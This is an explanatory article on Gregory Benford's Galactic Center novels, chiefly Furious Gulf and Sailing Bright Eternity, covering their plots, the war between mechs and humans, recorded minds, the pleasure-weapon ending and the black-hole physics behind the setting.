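# Gregory Benford's Furious Gulf and Sailing Bright Eternity: How the Galactic Center Novels End the War Between Machines and Organic Life

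## The war between machines and organic life in the first four novels, 1977 to 1989

The Galactic Center novels are a series of six science fiction books by the American physicist Gregory Benford about a war between organic life and the intelligent machines, called mechs, that dominate the galaxy. Benford began it in 1977 with *In the Ocean of Night* and followed that with *Across the Sea of Suns* in 1984, *Great Sky River* in 1987 and *Tides of Light* in 1989. The last two, *Furious Gulf* (1994) and *Sailing Bright Eternity* (1995), bring the war to an end and are written for readers who already know how it began and what the machines do with the people they catch.

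Benford, a native of Mobile, Alabama, took his doctorate at the University of California, San Diego, in 1967, according to Locus' 2012 profile, *Gregory Benford*. He joined the University of California, Irvine, in 1971. The SF Encyclopedia's *Benford, Gregory* lists him as professor of plasma physics and astrophysics there from 1979 to 2006. (A plasma is a gas so hot that electrons have come loose from its atoms.) For much of that time he studied the same region he was writing about. In *Gregory Benford Interview*, he told Jean Marie Ward that the UCLA astronomer Mark Morris showed him an image in the late 1980s of parallel radio filaments near the galactic center, each about 100 light-years long. He said he then built an electrodynamic model of what makes them shine. In *The Forward Thinker* (1994), he described the discharges to the Los Angeles Times as a form of immense lightning.

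He also told Ward that he had not really meant to write a series. The center of the galaxy attracted him because stars began forming there some 10 billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Sun. As he describes the premise, machine intelligence dominates the galaxy because it lasts longer than organic beings, which wear out.

### How the machines came to dominate

The first two books reach this idea slowly, through Nigel Walmsley, a British astronaut who works for NASA. In *In the Ocean of Night* he is sent to blow up Icarus, an object on course to strike India. He finds that it is an ancient, mostly hollow alien ship and delays the explosion for a week to explore it. Fifteen years later a machine probe, nicknamed the Snark by people on Earth, enters the solar system, and Walmsley goes out to meet it near the Moon. The Snark tells him that organic civilizations are unstable. After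 a brilliant period they eventually kill themselves, and the machines they built go on working and evolving, which is why human astronomers have heard nothing from the stars. But the Snark concedes that machines cannot truly compete with organic beings, who live "in the universe of essences". Walmsley's superiors fire a nuclear missile at the Snark, but it escapes.

*Across the Sea of Suns* puts Walmsley aboard the starship *Lancer*, which in 2061 reaches a planet whose inhabitants speak by radio, using organs in their bodies. They once had cities, but machines bombarded the planet from orbit and left an armed satellite, which Walmsley calls a Watcher. It reacts to advanced technology but not to anything built into an animal's body, so the survivors redesigned their nervous systems around silicon and transistors and kept broadcasting. At the star Ross 128, *Lancer* finds another Watcher over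 a frozen moon, where a much-reduced civilization survives beneath ten kilometers of ice. On Earth, alien sea creatures that the machines dropped into the oceans begin to attack, and the superpowers suspect one another and fight the nuclear war the machines wanted. *Lancer*'s crew turn their fusion exhaust on the Watcher and cripple it. Benford later extended this ending to connect it to the later books; the SF Encyclopedia lists an expanded edition from 1987. In the new pages, the humans board the Watcher, find a map of the galaxy and a fast ship, and leave for the galactic center.

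In these two books, the mechs' conduct shows what they want more clearly than anything they say. They treat an organic species as a danger once it has advanced technology, then cut it down and post a guard. The novelist Larry Niven, who reviewed the first three novels in Reason's *Horror Stories for Bright People*, described the mechs as self-replicating artificial intelligences whose makers destroyed themselves. He also explained that the war has no natural end because the machines always win, but life and intelligence keep appearing elsewhere. The war doesn't have two fixed sides, since mechs and organic species form alliances and change them.

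By the third and fourth books, the machines have much less to fear from humans and deal with them as pests. Benford told the Los Angeles Times, in *Bookends* (1989), that people in *Tides of Light* have about the standing, next to machine minds, "that cockroaches do in Manhattan", and that the machines treat them accordingly. Niven noticed that hunting humans is not a high priority for the mechs of *Great Sky River*, whose cities are busy raiding each other. Yet a few of the machines take extraordinary trouble over one small group of humans, and the reason is the main secret of the last two novels.

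### The fall of Snowglade

*Great Sky River* opens tens of thousands of years after *Across the Sea of Suns*, though published descriptions disagree on the number. A reviewer who signs as DED, in *Book Review* (2020), gives 35,000 years, based on a timeline at the back of the novel. Louis West, in *The Galactic Center Companion by Gregory Benford*, a review of Benford's 2014 guide, says the whole saga spans over 36,000 years, which is roughly consistent. Kleiner (2019), in *The Great Sky River Trilogy by Gregory Benford*, says only "more than twenty-eight thousand years in the future". The publisher's blurb gives "nearly 100,000 years", which matches none of the other figures.

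Benford's ships never exceed the speed of light, and the center is about 26,000 light-years from Earth, so the trip from Earth must take at least 26,000 years of Earth time. That rules out the "several thousand years" in John Cramer's 1987 Los Angeles Times review, *If Homer Were to Write Science Fiction*. The printed timeline is the most authoritative of these sources, and the gap is best given as 35,000 years.

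According to the same timeline, expeditions from Earth joined Walmsley's companions at the center, and humanity there enjoyed a second Renaissance that lasted thousands of years. This eventually drew the attention of the mechs, who slowly wore the humans down. On the planet Snowglade the war of attrition took about a thousand years, by Cramer's account. Mechs do badly in wet climates, so they dried out the green planet, leaving it cold and brown. The humans held on in fortified cities called Citadels until the mechs destroyed them in an attack the survivors call the Calamity.

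The story begins six years later. Killeen, a member of Family Bishop, still dreams of walking through the burning Citadel in search of his father, Abraham, whose body he never found. He finds his wife, Veronica, dead in the dream, as he did that day. His only remaining close relative is his young son, Toby. The Family is a clan of 278 people led by Fanny, an old and shrewd captain, and it survives by stealing food and parts from mech factories. Other clans on the planet, such as Rook, Knight and King, are also named after chess pieces.

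These people differ greatly from the humans of Walmsley's time. The adults stand about three meters tall and wear powered suits, and the Bishops have voted to switch off their sexual drive to save energy for running. Their bodies contain so many electronic parts that a mech can attack them with a signal, much as a virus attacks a computer. They understand almost none of this technology, and DED calls them "cybernetic cavemen". In the opening chapters of *Great Sky River*, Killeen hears his companions across a valley and does not know that radio waves carry their voices.

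### Aspects

Much of what the Families still know comes from recordings of their dead. An Aspect is a partial electronic recording of a dead person. A living person carries it on a chip in a slot along the upper spine and can talk to it. A Face is a similar recording that preserves less of the person. In *Great Sky River*, Killeen uses a fussy, arrogant Aspect named Arthur to read the memory of a mech he has destroyed, and a Face named Bud to translate between human and machine speech.

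The arrangement is uncomfortable for both host and Aspect. Aspects get only a little of what their host sees and feels, and they clamor for more. In the first chapters of *Tides of Light*, Killeen carries Ling, who once commanded starships and lectures him on how a captain should behave in front of a crew. Ling can detect a skeptical frown, and his chip is so large that Killeen had to give up several Faces to make room for it. The Bishops also have a laboratory for genetic work aboard their ship but no Aspect who knows how to use it. When Gianini, a young crewwoman, dies early in the book, she has been recorded on a chip for a year, but Killeen reflects that her Aspect might not wake for centuries.

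A mech can also prevent even this much rescue by inflicting what the Families call "suredeath". It scans the whole mind in one flash and destroys the nervous system in the process, leaving the Family nothing to record. The machine keeps its own copy of the mind, and the Mantis shows what happens to such copies.

### The Mantis and Fanny

The Mantis, the mech that kills Fanny, hunts by feeding false pictures into its victims' senses, so that they look straight at it and see bare rock. Fanny has fought mechs all her life, and her last advice to Killeen is not to believe what he sees. Brown (2018) explains in *Man Against Machine* that the Mantis is also hard to kill because it has spread its mind across several machines, so it comes back after Shibo, the last survivor of Family Knight, brings it down with a weapon of her own design. Benford calls such a mind an "anthology intelligence".

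The Bishops and Rooks reach a settlement of mud huts led by Hatchet, a captain from Family King. Hatchet has a bargain with a renegade mech, which protects the settlement in return for raids on other machines. Killeen joins one of these raids, hoping to find a way to repair Toby's legs, which a mech attack has paralyzed. He learns that the Mantis has been controlling Hatchet, and he learns what it wants from people. It has kept Fanny's mind and built a grotesque body in her likeness. It forces Hatchet to have sex with this body while Killeen watches, and Killeen shoots both Hatchet and the body.

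Kirkus Reviews (1987) described the Mantis as curious about human psychology and as a maker of repulsive "art forms" from the personalities it absorbs. So the scene with Fanny is an exhibit of this art, and its cruelty seems incidental to the Mantis, which is studying its material. Benford's *In the Ocean of Night* had a milder version ten years earlier, in which the Snark takes over the body of Walmsley's partner Alexandria just after her death and walks about in it to learn about Earth. Unlike the Snark, the Mantis also keeps the mind and works on it. In *Sailing Bright Eternity* the mechs defend this practice as a way of saving people.

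Killeen's way out comes from the Magnetic Mind, an intelligence made of magnetic fields that orbits the Eater of All Things, the giant black hole at the center of the galaxy. Earlier in the book, it speaks to him out of a magnetic storm, telling him not to build another Citadel and to ask for the *Argo*. Kleiner traces the message to Abraham, Killeen's missing father. The *Argo* turns out to be an ancient starship buried on Snowglade, and the Mantis helps recover it.

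Critics describe Killeen's parting from the Mantis differently. In Kleiner's summary, Killeen destroys the Mantis before he leaves. According to Kirkus Reviews, it is content to let the ship go because enough humans stay behind to supply it with subjects. Cramer wrote that the humans "perhaps even destroy" it. Both outcomes are possible because the Mantis has a mind in several bodies, and it does return in *Furious Gulf*. The Mantis also chose the ship's destination, and in *Tides of Light* Killeen still doesn't know why.

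### Quath and the road to the center

*Tides of Light* begins two years into the voyage, with Killeen as captain of fewer than two hundred people, close to the minimum needed to found a healthy colony. His first decision in the book is to send one of them, Gianini, to attack a mech vessel that has followed the *Argo* for a week. She finds that its weapons were already wrecked and that it had posed no danger to the *Argo*. She dies when a surge of current from the hulk burns out her suit.

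The Myriapodia are already mining the planet at the end of the voyage, which the Family names New Bishop. They are huge insect-like creatures, part animal and part machine, and enemies of the mechs. They are cutting the planet open with a cosmic string and drawing out molten metal to build with. A cosmic string is a thread of enormously dense energy that, according to some physical theories, could have survived from the early universe. The Myriapodia have little more regard for humans than the mechs do, and call them "Noughts".

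Benford tells part of the story from the point of view of Quath, a cyborg who is more reflective than her rivals. She captures Killeen, then releases him when she realizes that the Magnetic Mind takes a special interest in him. He falls all the way through the planet, down the shaft the string has cut, and survives. Quath matters to the later books because she breaks the pattern of the war so far. Her species fights mechs and tramples humans, but she ends up as the Family's ally.

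Other humans on New Bishop, the Card Tribes, are led by a fanatic called His Supremacy, who is half mech and wants a fight to the death with the Myriapodia. Humans and cyborgs fight on both sides of the final battle. His Supremacy dies in it, and so does Shibo, who by now is Killeen's lover and Toby's friend. The Family saves a recording of her, and Toby receives it as his first Aspect. Then the *Argo* leaves for the galactic center, and Quath travels with it.

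## Furious Gulf, 1994: the flight into the black hole's refuge

The fifth novel, *Furious Gulf* (1994; reissued in 2005), follows Toby rather than his father, Killeen. Toby is 18, according to Chip Barnett's School Library Journal review, and old enough to see Killeen as the crew does. More than a year after Shibo's death, Killeen is withdrawn and spends hours alone on the *Argo*'s hull. The ship has lost some of its gardens, and nobody knows how to regrow them. In the first chapter, Toby walks along the hull to tell his father that about a dozen more people are sick and that the Family is starving.

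Part of the trouble is that the ship's builders expected educated passengers. The sewage system feeds the crops, and following its instructions requires knowledge of the "Perfect Gas Law", the school-physics rule that links the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Nobody can follow them, so the seals keep bursting and Toby has to mop up.

The Family can't settle on a planet either. Toby has learned that about a million stars crowd into each cubic light-year at the center, and that they pass so close to one another that they strip away one another's planets. A planet adrift there would freeze, and nothing would grow on it. (His lesson allows one star to the same volume near Earth, which is too many. The real figure is about one star in a few hundred cubic light-years.)

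Killeen's habit of pacing the hull saves the crew for the moment. He and Toby see a green, snakelike creature at the edge of a dark cloud of gas and dust, sailing on the pressure of starlight and swallowing blue balls. He reasons that the blue balls must eat something smaller, and that something at the bottom of the food chain must live on light and drifting molecules, as plants do. He also reasons that people should be able to digest some of this life, since the chemistry is the same everywhere, and he sends the crew out to hunt.

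Toby wants to stay in the cloud and rest, but Killeen will stop only for supplies. He thinks the Family's past lies somewhere at True Center, although his evidence is a few old records that hint at something there. According to the Publishers Weekly review of *Furious Gulf* (1994), the crew comes close to mutiny as food runs short, the mechs draw nearer and Killeen grows more determined to go on.

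### The debate among the machines

After the first chapter, Benford turns to a conversation among mech intelligences who rank above the machines that hunt humans. Publishers Weekly called them "bodiless, perhaps egoless". "Egoless" fits better than "bodiless", because the passage begins with a body, a huge revolving hull of ceramic and titanium marked by the worn rims of old craters. But the mind inside it spreads across great distances and barely distinguishes itself from the others. The speakers say "we/you" where humans would say "I" or "you", and one of them despises humans for communicating linearly. Benford returned to this idea in a related story, "A Hunger for the Infinite", in which, as West noted, mechs think in non-linear ways and struggle to communicate with organic beings.

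The mechs debate whether to destroy the *Argo*. One argues that humans are vermin, nearly extinct already, and that the mechs should finish the ancient task of wiping them out. It adds that mechs, unlike humans, can direct their own evolution. Another replies that humans could once rewrite their own heredity and have proved strangely hard to exterminate. The oldest mech records also suggest that humans may carry information harmful to mechs.

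The mechs cannot find out what this information is because something in their own deep programming blocks the knowledge, which one of them calls odd. They can't be sure the records are right, but they don't dare assume they are wrong, and they expect minds above their own to judge what they do. So the debate, which closes with the words "A trap," ends in a compromise. The mechs will first send scouts to find the ship and let the usual hunters do some minor damage, then record the humans before killing them.

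This is the series' first good explanation of why machines with so little to fear from humans go to such trouble over one family. The remark about heredity also hints at where the information is, though Benford doesn't reveal what it is until the last novel.

The *Argo* soon comes upon a Chandelier, one of the derelict cities that humans built in space at the height of their power. Walmsley later tells Toby that people from Earth did most of the building, with a mixture of human and captured mech technology. The Bishops go in to explore, and a bomb destroys the Chandelier. Kleiner (2019), in *The Great Sky River Trilogy*, describes the bomb as being as old as the city, so someone must have planted it long before the debate about the *Argo*, and it is perhaps not the trap the mechs have in mind.

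### Shibo inside Toby

In *Furious Gulf*, Toby carries a recording of Shibo called a Personality, which is fuller than an Aspect. The blogger daviddrazul (2024) says that Shibo's chip connects to Toby's internal computer system. In his review, also posted on Goodreads, he explains that Personalities rank above all other recordings. They take up a great deal of memory and, given enough time, can override the person who carries them.

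| Recording | How much of the dead person it keeps | What it does in the novels |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Less than an Aspect | Bud translates between human and machine speech for Killeen |
| Aspect | A partial recording | Isaac gives Toby lessons in subjects such as chemistry |
| Personality | The fullest of the three | Shibo begins to take over Toby's mind |

Publishers Weekly describes the chip as holding both Shibo's skills and her personality. The official reason for keeping it is her skills. She designed the weapon that brought down the Mantis in *Great Sky River*, and the people aboard the ship can't read their own manuals, so they have good reason to save what she knew. But the Family can't consult her skills without also keeping her awake inside somebody, and Toby, who carries her, is still working out who he is. Shibo starts to override him. Another Goodreads reviewer, Mouldy Squid,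 describes her as gaining more and more control over his sense of self.

The chip also strains the relationship between father and son. Killeen can't talk to Toby without knowing that Shibo is there as well. When a conversation begins to sound like one between father and son, daviddrazul writes, Killeen goes back to being a captain addressing a member of his crew. Toby often has to speak to his father in front of other people, and what he means as a son's worry sounds like insubordination. Killeen defends the arrangement on the ground that Shibo was a valuable member of the crew, but Toby suspects that he can't let her go. The reviewer thinks they're both right, which makes the quarrel hard to settle. Killeen has a sound reason as captain for an arrangement he also badly wants as a bereaved lover, and it harms his son's mind.

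An Aspect like Isaac preserves enough of a person to teach its host, but too little to take control. The Family has saved more of Shibo than that, which puts Toby in danger because her recording could take control of him.

### The dive toward the Eater

The *Argo* heads for the Eater of All Things with mechs behind it. The Magnetic Mind helps the ship, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Furious Gulf* (1994). In Kleiner's summary, the *Argo* enters the ergosphere, a region just outside the horizon of a spinning black hole, the surface from which nothing can return. Inside the ergosphere, the hole drags space around with it so strongly that nothing can stand still, but a ship can still escape.

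Kleiner writes that an object can enter a hole this large along its edges without being physically destroyed. A simple calculation supports this, but only as an illustration, because it treats the hole as if it did not spin.

Gravity stretches a body because it pulls harder on the near end than on the far end. For a body of length h at a distance r from a mass M, the difference in acceleration between the two ends is 2GMh/r³, where G is the gravitational constant. The horizon's radius is r_s = 2GM/c², where c is the speed of light, so at the horizon the difference is c²h/r_s². A hole with twice the mass has twice the radius, so the stretching at its horizon is a quarter as strong.

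The real black hole at the center of the Milky Way has about 4.3 million times the mass of the Sun. Astronomers know this from tracking the stars that orbit it with instruments such as GRAVITY, which combines infrared light from four telescopes (Crowl, 2023, *Into the Maelström*). The hole's horizon has a radius of about 12.7 million kilometers, and the stretching across a 2-meter body there is about 0.001 m/s², roughly one ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity. A Bishop three meters tall would feel 50 percent more and still not notice. A hole of 10 solar masses has a horizon radius of only about 30 kilometers, where the stretching across the same 2-meter body would be some 200 million m/s². The body would be torn apart long before it reached that horizon.

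The crew therefore has much more to fear from radiation, hot gas and mechs than from the hole's gravity. They reach Port Athena, the entrance to the Esty.

### What the Esty is

"Esty" comes from the letters S and T, for space-time. The place is made of space-time that its makers compressed until it behaves like solid matter, so people can walk on it. Mouldy Squid explains that time becomes so compact that it forms a substance, Time Stone, which can take on all kinds of physical shapes. In Benford's *Sailing Bright Eternity* (1995; reissued in 2005), Walmsley remembers standing on a dry ridge there, with more desert curving overhead in place of a sky. There was dirt and air, and the plants were odd but acceptable.

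Benford calls the Esty "alien-made", and the Bishops find people already living in it, the descendants of a much older human civilization. It orbits inside the rim of the disk of hot gas that circles the black hole. Some people call it the Wedge because it seems jammed in so close to the hole. Its other name, the Labyrinth, suits its interior, where space folds into many separate regions called Lanes. Each Lane has its own shifting landscape. One may hold a city and another a desert, and a traveler can fall from one into the next without understanding how.

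The Lanes also differ in how fast time passes. Toby first notices this when he walks too far from the *Argo* into the city and his internal clock falls behind the ship's. Walmsley later tells him that they are in a "descended Lane", near the bottom of a steep slope of gravity, where time runs very slowly compared with flat space far from the hole. Walmsley has used such Lanes to store himself while history went on outside.

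A clock hovering at radius r outside a non-spinning black hole runs at √(1 − r_s/r) times the rate of a distant clock, where r_s is the radius of the horizon. For one year there to equal a thousand years outside, this factor must be 1/1,000. Squaring gives 1 − r_s/r = 1/1,000,000, so r must exceed r_s by about one part in a million. For a hole of 4.3 million solar masses, whose horizon has a radius of 12.7 million kilometers, that is roughly 13 kilometers above the horizon. At about 51 kilometers, one year would equal only 500 outside. Since small changes in height make such a large difference this close to the horizon, it makes some sense that neighboring Lanes keep such different time.

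The 13 kilometers is a difference in r, the distance around the hole divided by 2π. Measured with a ruler lowered to the horizon, the distance would be about 25,000 kilometers, because space there is strongly curved. Hovering at that height would take an acceleration more than 300 million times gravity on Earth, so the Esty has to orbit. Around a hole that doesn't spin, the closest stable orbit lies at three times the horizon's radius, and a clock on it still runs at about 71 percent of the outside rate. But if the hole spins very close to the greatest possible rate, stable orbits reach almost down to the horizon, and clocks on them can run as slowly as Benford needs.

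Slow time would also let Walmsley live to meet Toby. About 35,000 years pass between *Across the Sea of Suns* and the fall of Snowglade's Citadels. The journey from Earth took at least 26,000 of them, and time also passes slowly aboard a ship traveling near the speed of light. That leaves at most about 9,000 years to spend at the center. At a ratio of a thousand to one, he would age at most about nine years there.

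The solid ground is less plausible. General relativity allows space-time to carry energy without matter, as gravitational waves do, but nobody knows how to pack that energy into something a person could stand on. Benford wrote an afterword on the novel's scientific background, which Author Wars' *Furious Gulf* page for the first edition dates to June 1993. Roger Burk, writing on Goodreads, reports Benford's assurance that everything in the story is consistent with the known laws of physics, but is doubtful himself. His doubt is probably justified for the Time Stone, though the slow clocks and the gentle horizon are more credible.

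One of the Highers, the advanced beings who protect organic species in the Esty, tells Walmsley, "No place is safe. This is safer." The great machines farther out live on the energy that pours from around the black hole, but they don't risk going near it. Other mechs do enter the Esty, but they must search a maze that keeps changing, and people in the slow Lanes can wait out dangers that last for centuries outside.

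### Toby's flight through the Lanes

The Bishops get a poor welcome at Port Athena. Kleiner mentions a dwarf who guards the gate, but he may be of ordinary height, since the Bishops are giants by Earth standards and Toby also thinks of Walmsley as a dwarf. The Bishops and the locals misunderstand each other, and according to daviddrazul, the locals use their advantage rather than help their distant relatives. Toby has an outburst during the negotiations, and Killeen locks him in the brig. When Toby hears what happened in his absence, he believes he was set up.

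Toby runs away from his father with Quath, who acts as guide and guard, and they tumble into the Lanes. The mechs then break into the Esty, apparently searching for Toby in particular. The Mantis returns and shoots Quath down. Toby goes on alone through shifting landscapes, with Shibo's needy voice in his head.

The mechs behind him kill all the humans they can find. He has seen such slaughter on Snowglade, but he knows mechs don't usually spend so much effort on vermin. The deaths weigh on him because he is the one the mechs want.

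Toby does not lose himself to Shibo, though the reviewers don't say what finally becomes of her chip. Barnett writes that he ends the book with "mature uncertainty and strength of will", and the Goodreads reviewer Tomislav also thinks that his human will survives. Tomislav quotes a late passage in which Toby decides that Family was a fiction that kept people from seeing the gulf around them, and a truthful one because it let them carry on. Having seen the gulf himself, he feels free. In the opening scene of *Sailing Bright Eternity*, he ignores his Aspects when they try to break in with information.

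At the end of *Furious Gulf*, Toby meets an old man who brings him a message from Killeen and claims to belong to "Family Brit". The man is Nigel Walmsley, the astronaut of the first two novels. The name is a joke about being British, but Toby takes it seriously because for him a Family is the largest group a person can come from, and Earth is probably a legend.

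## Sailing Bright Eternity, 1995: recorded minds, the pleasure weapon and the end of the war

*Sailing Bright Eternity* opens with a prologue about the machines that live around the black hole, most of which have nothing to do with hunting humans. No people appear in it. The book then continues the conversation that ended *Furious Gulf*. Walmsley, who is naked, gaunt and hundreds of years old, sits with Toby in a place called the Magnetic Mountain and tries to explain the war to him while mechs close in.

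### Life around the black hole

The simplest of these machines are the photovores, huge thin sheets that hang above and below the disk of hot gas and feed on its light. Some species absorb infrared and others ultraviolet. The light's pressure holds them up. They signal their positions to one another in what Benford calls songs, and they give off microwaves as waste. Now and then a predator called a metallovore drifts down from the dust on mirrored wings and scoops up photovores that have bunched together. Electric fields inside it sort the wreckage into elements, which come out of its fusion fires as pure ingots. The metallovore has parasites, orange-brown lumps like barnacles that eat scraps off its skin and clear away dust that could jam it.

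Metallovores most easily catch photovores with poor orbits or tarnished surfaces, so their hunting leaves the efficient ones alive. Benford says natural selection improved the predators' codes, and that without metallovores the community would become less varied and gather less energy. He worked out much more of this ecology than the novels needed. West, reviewing the 2014 guide to the series, had never read anything quite as extensive.

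The photovore herds are also something like livestock. Intelligences farther out, which the photovores barely sense, decide where the herds fly and depend on the energy of the disk. This "mechsphere" fills hundreds of cubic light-years, and the Mantis is a specialist within it. Kirkus Reviews described such hunters in 1987 as machines the mechs had evolved in retaliation for human raids on their factories. Even if Family Bishop beat every hunter, the photovores would keep grazing and the intelligences that direct them would keep living off the disk, so to end the war the humans need something that works on mechs in general.

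In *Galactic Center Two*, a chapter of his 2014 study of Benford, George Slusser finds in the first two novels the idea that evolution leaves no clear boundary between machine and organism. The prologue takes this further by giving the photovores feelings. The metallovore swallows them without noticing "their pain, their mortal fears". If evolved machines can suffer, a weapon that works on them through pleasure is less strange.

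Walmsley doesn't rank humans high in this company. Toby has grown up on stories of the Great Times, when people ruled the Galactic Center. Walmsley tells him that even then they were rats in the wall, "just a higher class of rat". He doubts that all the surviving Families add up to a tenth of the British population of his day, which would be fewer than six million people. Radiation causes stillbirths and deformities among them. Organic cells fall apart easily, he says, but that also makes organic life evolve faster.

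The Highers are above humans and ordinary mechs, and they made the Esty using the black hole's energy, according to Kirkus Reviews. The one Walmsley meets looks like a flickering ball of motes. When he asks who it is, it answers that this would be impossible to say.

The Old Ones came before everyone else. Walmsley tells Toby that clays on ancient seashores formed complicated crystal lattices that could copy themselves. They ran on electricity, some of it from crystals that produce a current when squeezed. Later they let algae capture sunlight and drew off the energy, "rather like farmers". Eventually they combined with magnetic structures, in a union that Walmsley finds hard to describe. Toby thinks Walmsley is describing living dirt, and guesses from a chart that the process began more than twelve billion years ago. The idea goes back to the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's proposal that life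 on Earth started with self-copying clay crystals, though he didn't suggest that the clay could think. The Old Ones have sometimes helped humans, and Walmsley calls them "capricious, but crucial".

### Saved or stored

Long before he meets Toby, Walmsley stands on a dry ridge in the Esty with Carlos, a friend who has traveled with him to the center. Carlos has just made a good joke when a pulse of energy bursts his spine a few centimeters below the neck. He falls on his face without putting out his hands. A Higher arrives, says it is slightly late, and tells Walmsley that the Mantis was harvesting Carlos and that "He is saved." When Walmsley asks whether it means stored, it replies, "To mechanicals it is the same thing." Walmsley says, "Not to us."

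Given what they are, the mechs have a reasonable case for recording humans. A mech like the Mantis, whose mind is spread across several bodies, survives as long as its pattern is kept somewhere, so losing a body is an inconvenience. Humans wear out in a few decades, and everything they know is lost when they die. A machine that records a person completely, destroying a body that would have failed anyway, might sincerely think it had done that person a favor.

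But the Mantis doesn't act as though it believes this. If the mind it took from Fanny really was Fanny, the Mantis rescued her to make a grotesque exhibit of her, and if the mind was only a copy, the Mantis murdered her. Even a perfect record would give Carlos no say in when he was recorded or what his killer did with him afterward.

The human case is harder to state because the Families have carried their own dead on chips for generations, in recordings much poorer than the mechs'. They have no reason to listen to an Aspect if they think a recording is nothing, but if they think it is somebody, they should worry about keeping it in a slot in the spine, where it begs to see and feel a little more.

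The Families differ from the Mantis in that they don't kill people to record them. They can consistently value a recording and still consider the death a loss. This position is weaker than Walmsley's flat "Not to us", but it fits the way they live.

It also fits the way Walmsley lives by the time he talks to Toby. His wife, Nikka, now speaks to him only in his sensorium, the inner space where his electronics feed his senses. He refers to her in the past tense when telling Toby one of her jokes, yet she warns him that mechs are gathering, finishes a line of T. S. Eliot for him and tells him to get on with his story. He thinks of the sensorium as a quiet library "where most of the people were books". He also tells Toby he has a more personal name for the Magnetic Mountain, which may be a hint that she is stored there. When Nikka calls Toby "a key to saving us", she seems to count herself among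 those who can still be saved.

Benford himself has doubts about how much of a person a recording can hold. In *Last Things*, a column for The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction, Benford (2003) distinguishes digital storage, which works in separate steps, from analog storage, which varies smoothly, like the groove of an LP. Nobody knows which the brain uses. If it is partly analog, he writes, some of our finer thoughts and feelings may not survive digital copying. In that case, even an honest mech would save a little less of Carlos than it thought.

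### The Grey Mech and the end of the stars

Walmsley had no children when he set out for the center, but he and Nikka raise a family in the Esty. Then a machine called the Grey Mech breaks in. According to Kirkus Reviews, it blasts them into the extremely distant future through a wormhole, a tunnel linking distant parts of space-time. These events must be part of the story Walmsley is telling Toby, because Nikka is only a voice by the time Toby appears.

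In that future the mechs are turning themselves into plasmas, thin gases of electrons and positrons, to survive the heat death of the universe. A positron is the electron's antiparticle, with the same mass and the opposite charge. Heat death is the state in which energy has spread out so evenly that none of it can do any work, so no stars shine and machines have nothing to run on.

The mechs have to give up metal because metal may not last. Benford writes in his column that most physicists suspect protons, which are found in every atom, decay after about 10³⁴ years, although they have never measured the proton's lifetime. That is roughly a trillion trillion times the present age of the universe. After that, the Local Group of galaxies would be a swarm of electrons, positrons and dark matter. He thinks thoughts and memories could survive in complicated circuits and magnetic fields within clouds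 of these particles.

Benford suggests that positronium, an "atom" in which an electron and a positron circle each other, might serve as a building material. But the two particles normally destroy each other in less than a millionth of a second, and a mind made of positronium would have to prevent this. A free positron moving slowly through electrons of density n lasts about 1/(πr²cn), where r is the classical radius of the electron (2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ meters) and c is the speed of light. For it to last 10³⁴ years, there can be only one electron in a cube about 13,000 kilometers on a side, slightly more than the width of the Earth. The attraction between the particles would make the real limit stricter, while magnetic fields that kept them apart would relax it. The mechs' new bodies could perhaps exist, but they would be enormous and almost empty.

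Such minds would also think very slowly. Benford takes this idea from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who argued in 1979 that life could go on forever with a limited store of energy if it kept cooling down and hibernated for longer and longer periods. If each thought uses half as much energy as the one before, the total follows the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which never adds up to more than 2. A mind could then have any number of thoughts without using more than twice the energy of the first.

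In the column, Benford adds two conditions, both bad for the mechs. Only analog minds can keep economizing in this way, because a digital mind works like a ratchet, and in a cold enough universe nothing has the energy to push it to the next notch. The expansion of the universe also must not accelerate forever, since that would limit how large and complex anything can become. Astronomers discovered the acceleration in 1998, three years after *Sailing Bright Eternity* appeared, so the eternity of the title seemed more plausible when Benford wrote the novel than it does now.

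The mechs set about leaving ordinary matter behind, though the SF Encyclopedia describes the Families as the ones seeking transcendence, in their refuge at the heart of the galaxy. A mech that becomes a cloud of particles has to believe that it survives as long as its pattern does, so the mechs are also trusting their own doctrine about Carlos.

### The codes in the Bishops' genes

Back in the Esty, the mechs gain the advantage and Toby is alone again. He travels for a long time on a river of space-time that resembles Mark Twain's Mississippi, with riverboats and towns along the banks, before he finds Killeen.

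Meanwhile, the Highers have been using Walmsley as their go-between with the Bishops. They prompt him to rediscover what the mechs feared in *Furious Gulf*, a set of infective programs hidden in the Family's genes that destroys mechs by giving them intense pleasure. According to the publisher's summary, Toby, Killeen and Abraham each carry a piece of the secret without knowing it. Abraham's message put Killeen aboard the *Argo*, Killeen's stubbornness brought the ship to the center, and Toby is the one the mechs hunt through the Lanes. The summary describes Abraham as long dead, but Chris, a Goodreads reviewer, lists him among the active characters, along with copies of several of them, so perhaps characters in this book can remain active after death.

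Ordinary inheritance may explain why it might take three generations to complete the message. A father passes on half of his genes, so a piece of code that Abraham carries in a single copy has an even chance of reaching Killeen and one chance in four of reaching Toby. The pieces would scatter over the generations, so no single Bishop would be likely to have them all. Genes are also a good place to hide a message from mechs, who keep a person's mind and leave the body on the ground.

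The humans of the Great Times most likely put the codes there. The mechs in *Furious Gulf* recall that humans could once rewrite their own heredity. Walmsley tells Toby about a second wave of people from Earth who were "much better" than his own companions and worked miracles with captured mech equipment. They may well have come because of the reports he sent home every thousand light-years or so, though he learned how important these were only much later. They would have had the skill and a supply of mechs to study. Older powers could also have helped, and it is unclear who put the block in the mechs' programming that keeps them from knowing what the danger is.

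The weapon uses the mechs' own method against them by attacking a body with a signal. A mind spread over many machines is hard to shoot, but its parts have to keep communicating, which should help anything infectious spread. The idea that pleasure could kill is also believable. Laboratory rats that can stimulate the reward centers of their own brains will neglect food to keep doing so, and a mech that stopped maintaining itself near the black hole wouldn't last long.

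The codes probably destroy the mechs hunting humans at the center, while others survive to become plasma. Kirkus Reviews says the codes will destroy the mechs, but Walmsley saw a future in which mechs still exist and change their form. The codes can't destroy every mech unless using them also cancels that future.

The war ends for the Bishops in a last fight with the Mantis. David, another Goodreads reviewer, thought the book needed this scene because the Mantis had caused so much suffering, and he found its resolution unexpected but fitting.

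### Objections to the ending

A reviewer on LibraryThing calls the solution "an implausible MacGuffin", meaning a device that exists only to drive the plot. He thinks a secret weapon doesn't answer the strong question the series raises, which is how organic beings can survive in the long run against machines that learn faster and have fewer limits. Tim, on Goodreads, finds the mechs' weakness for pleasure an interesting idea but dislikes that it leads to a hero who is born to be the savior.

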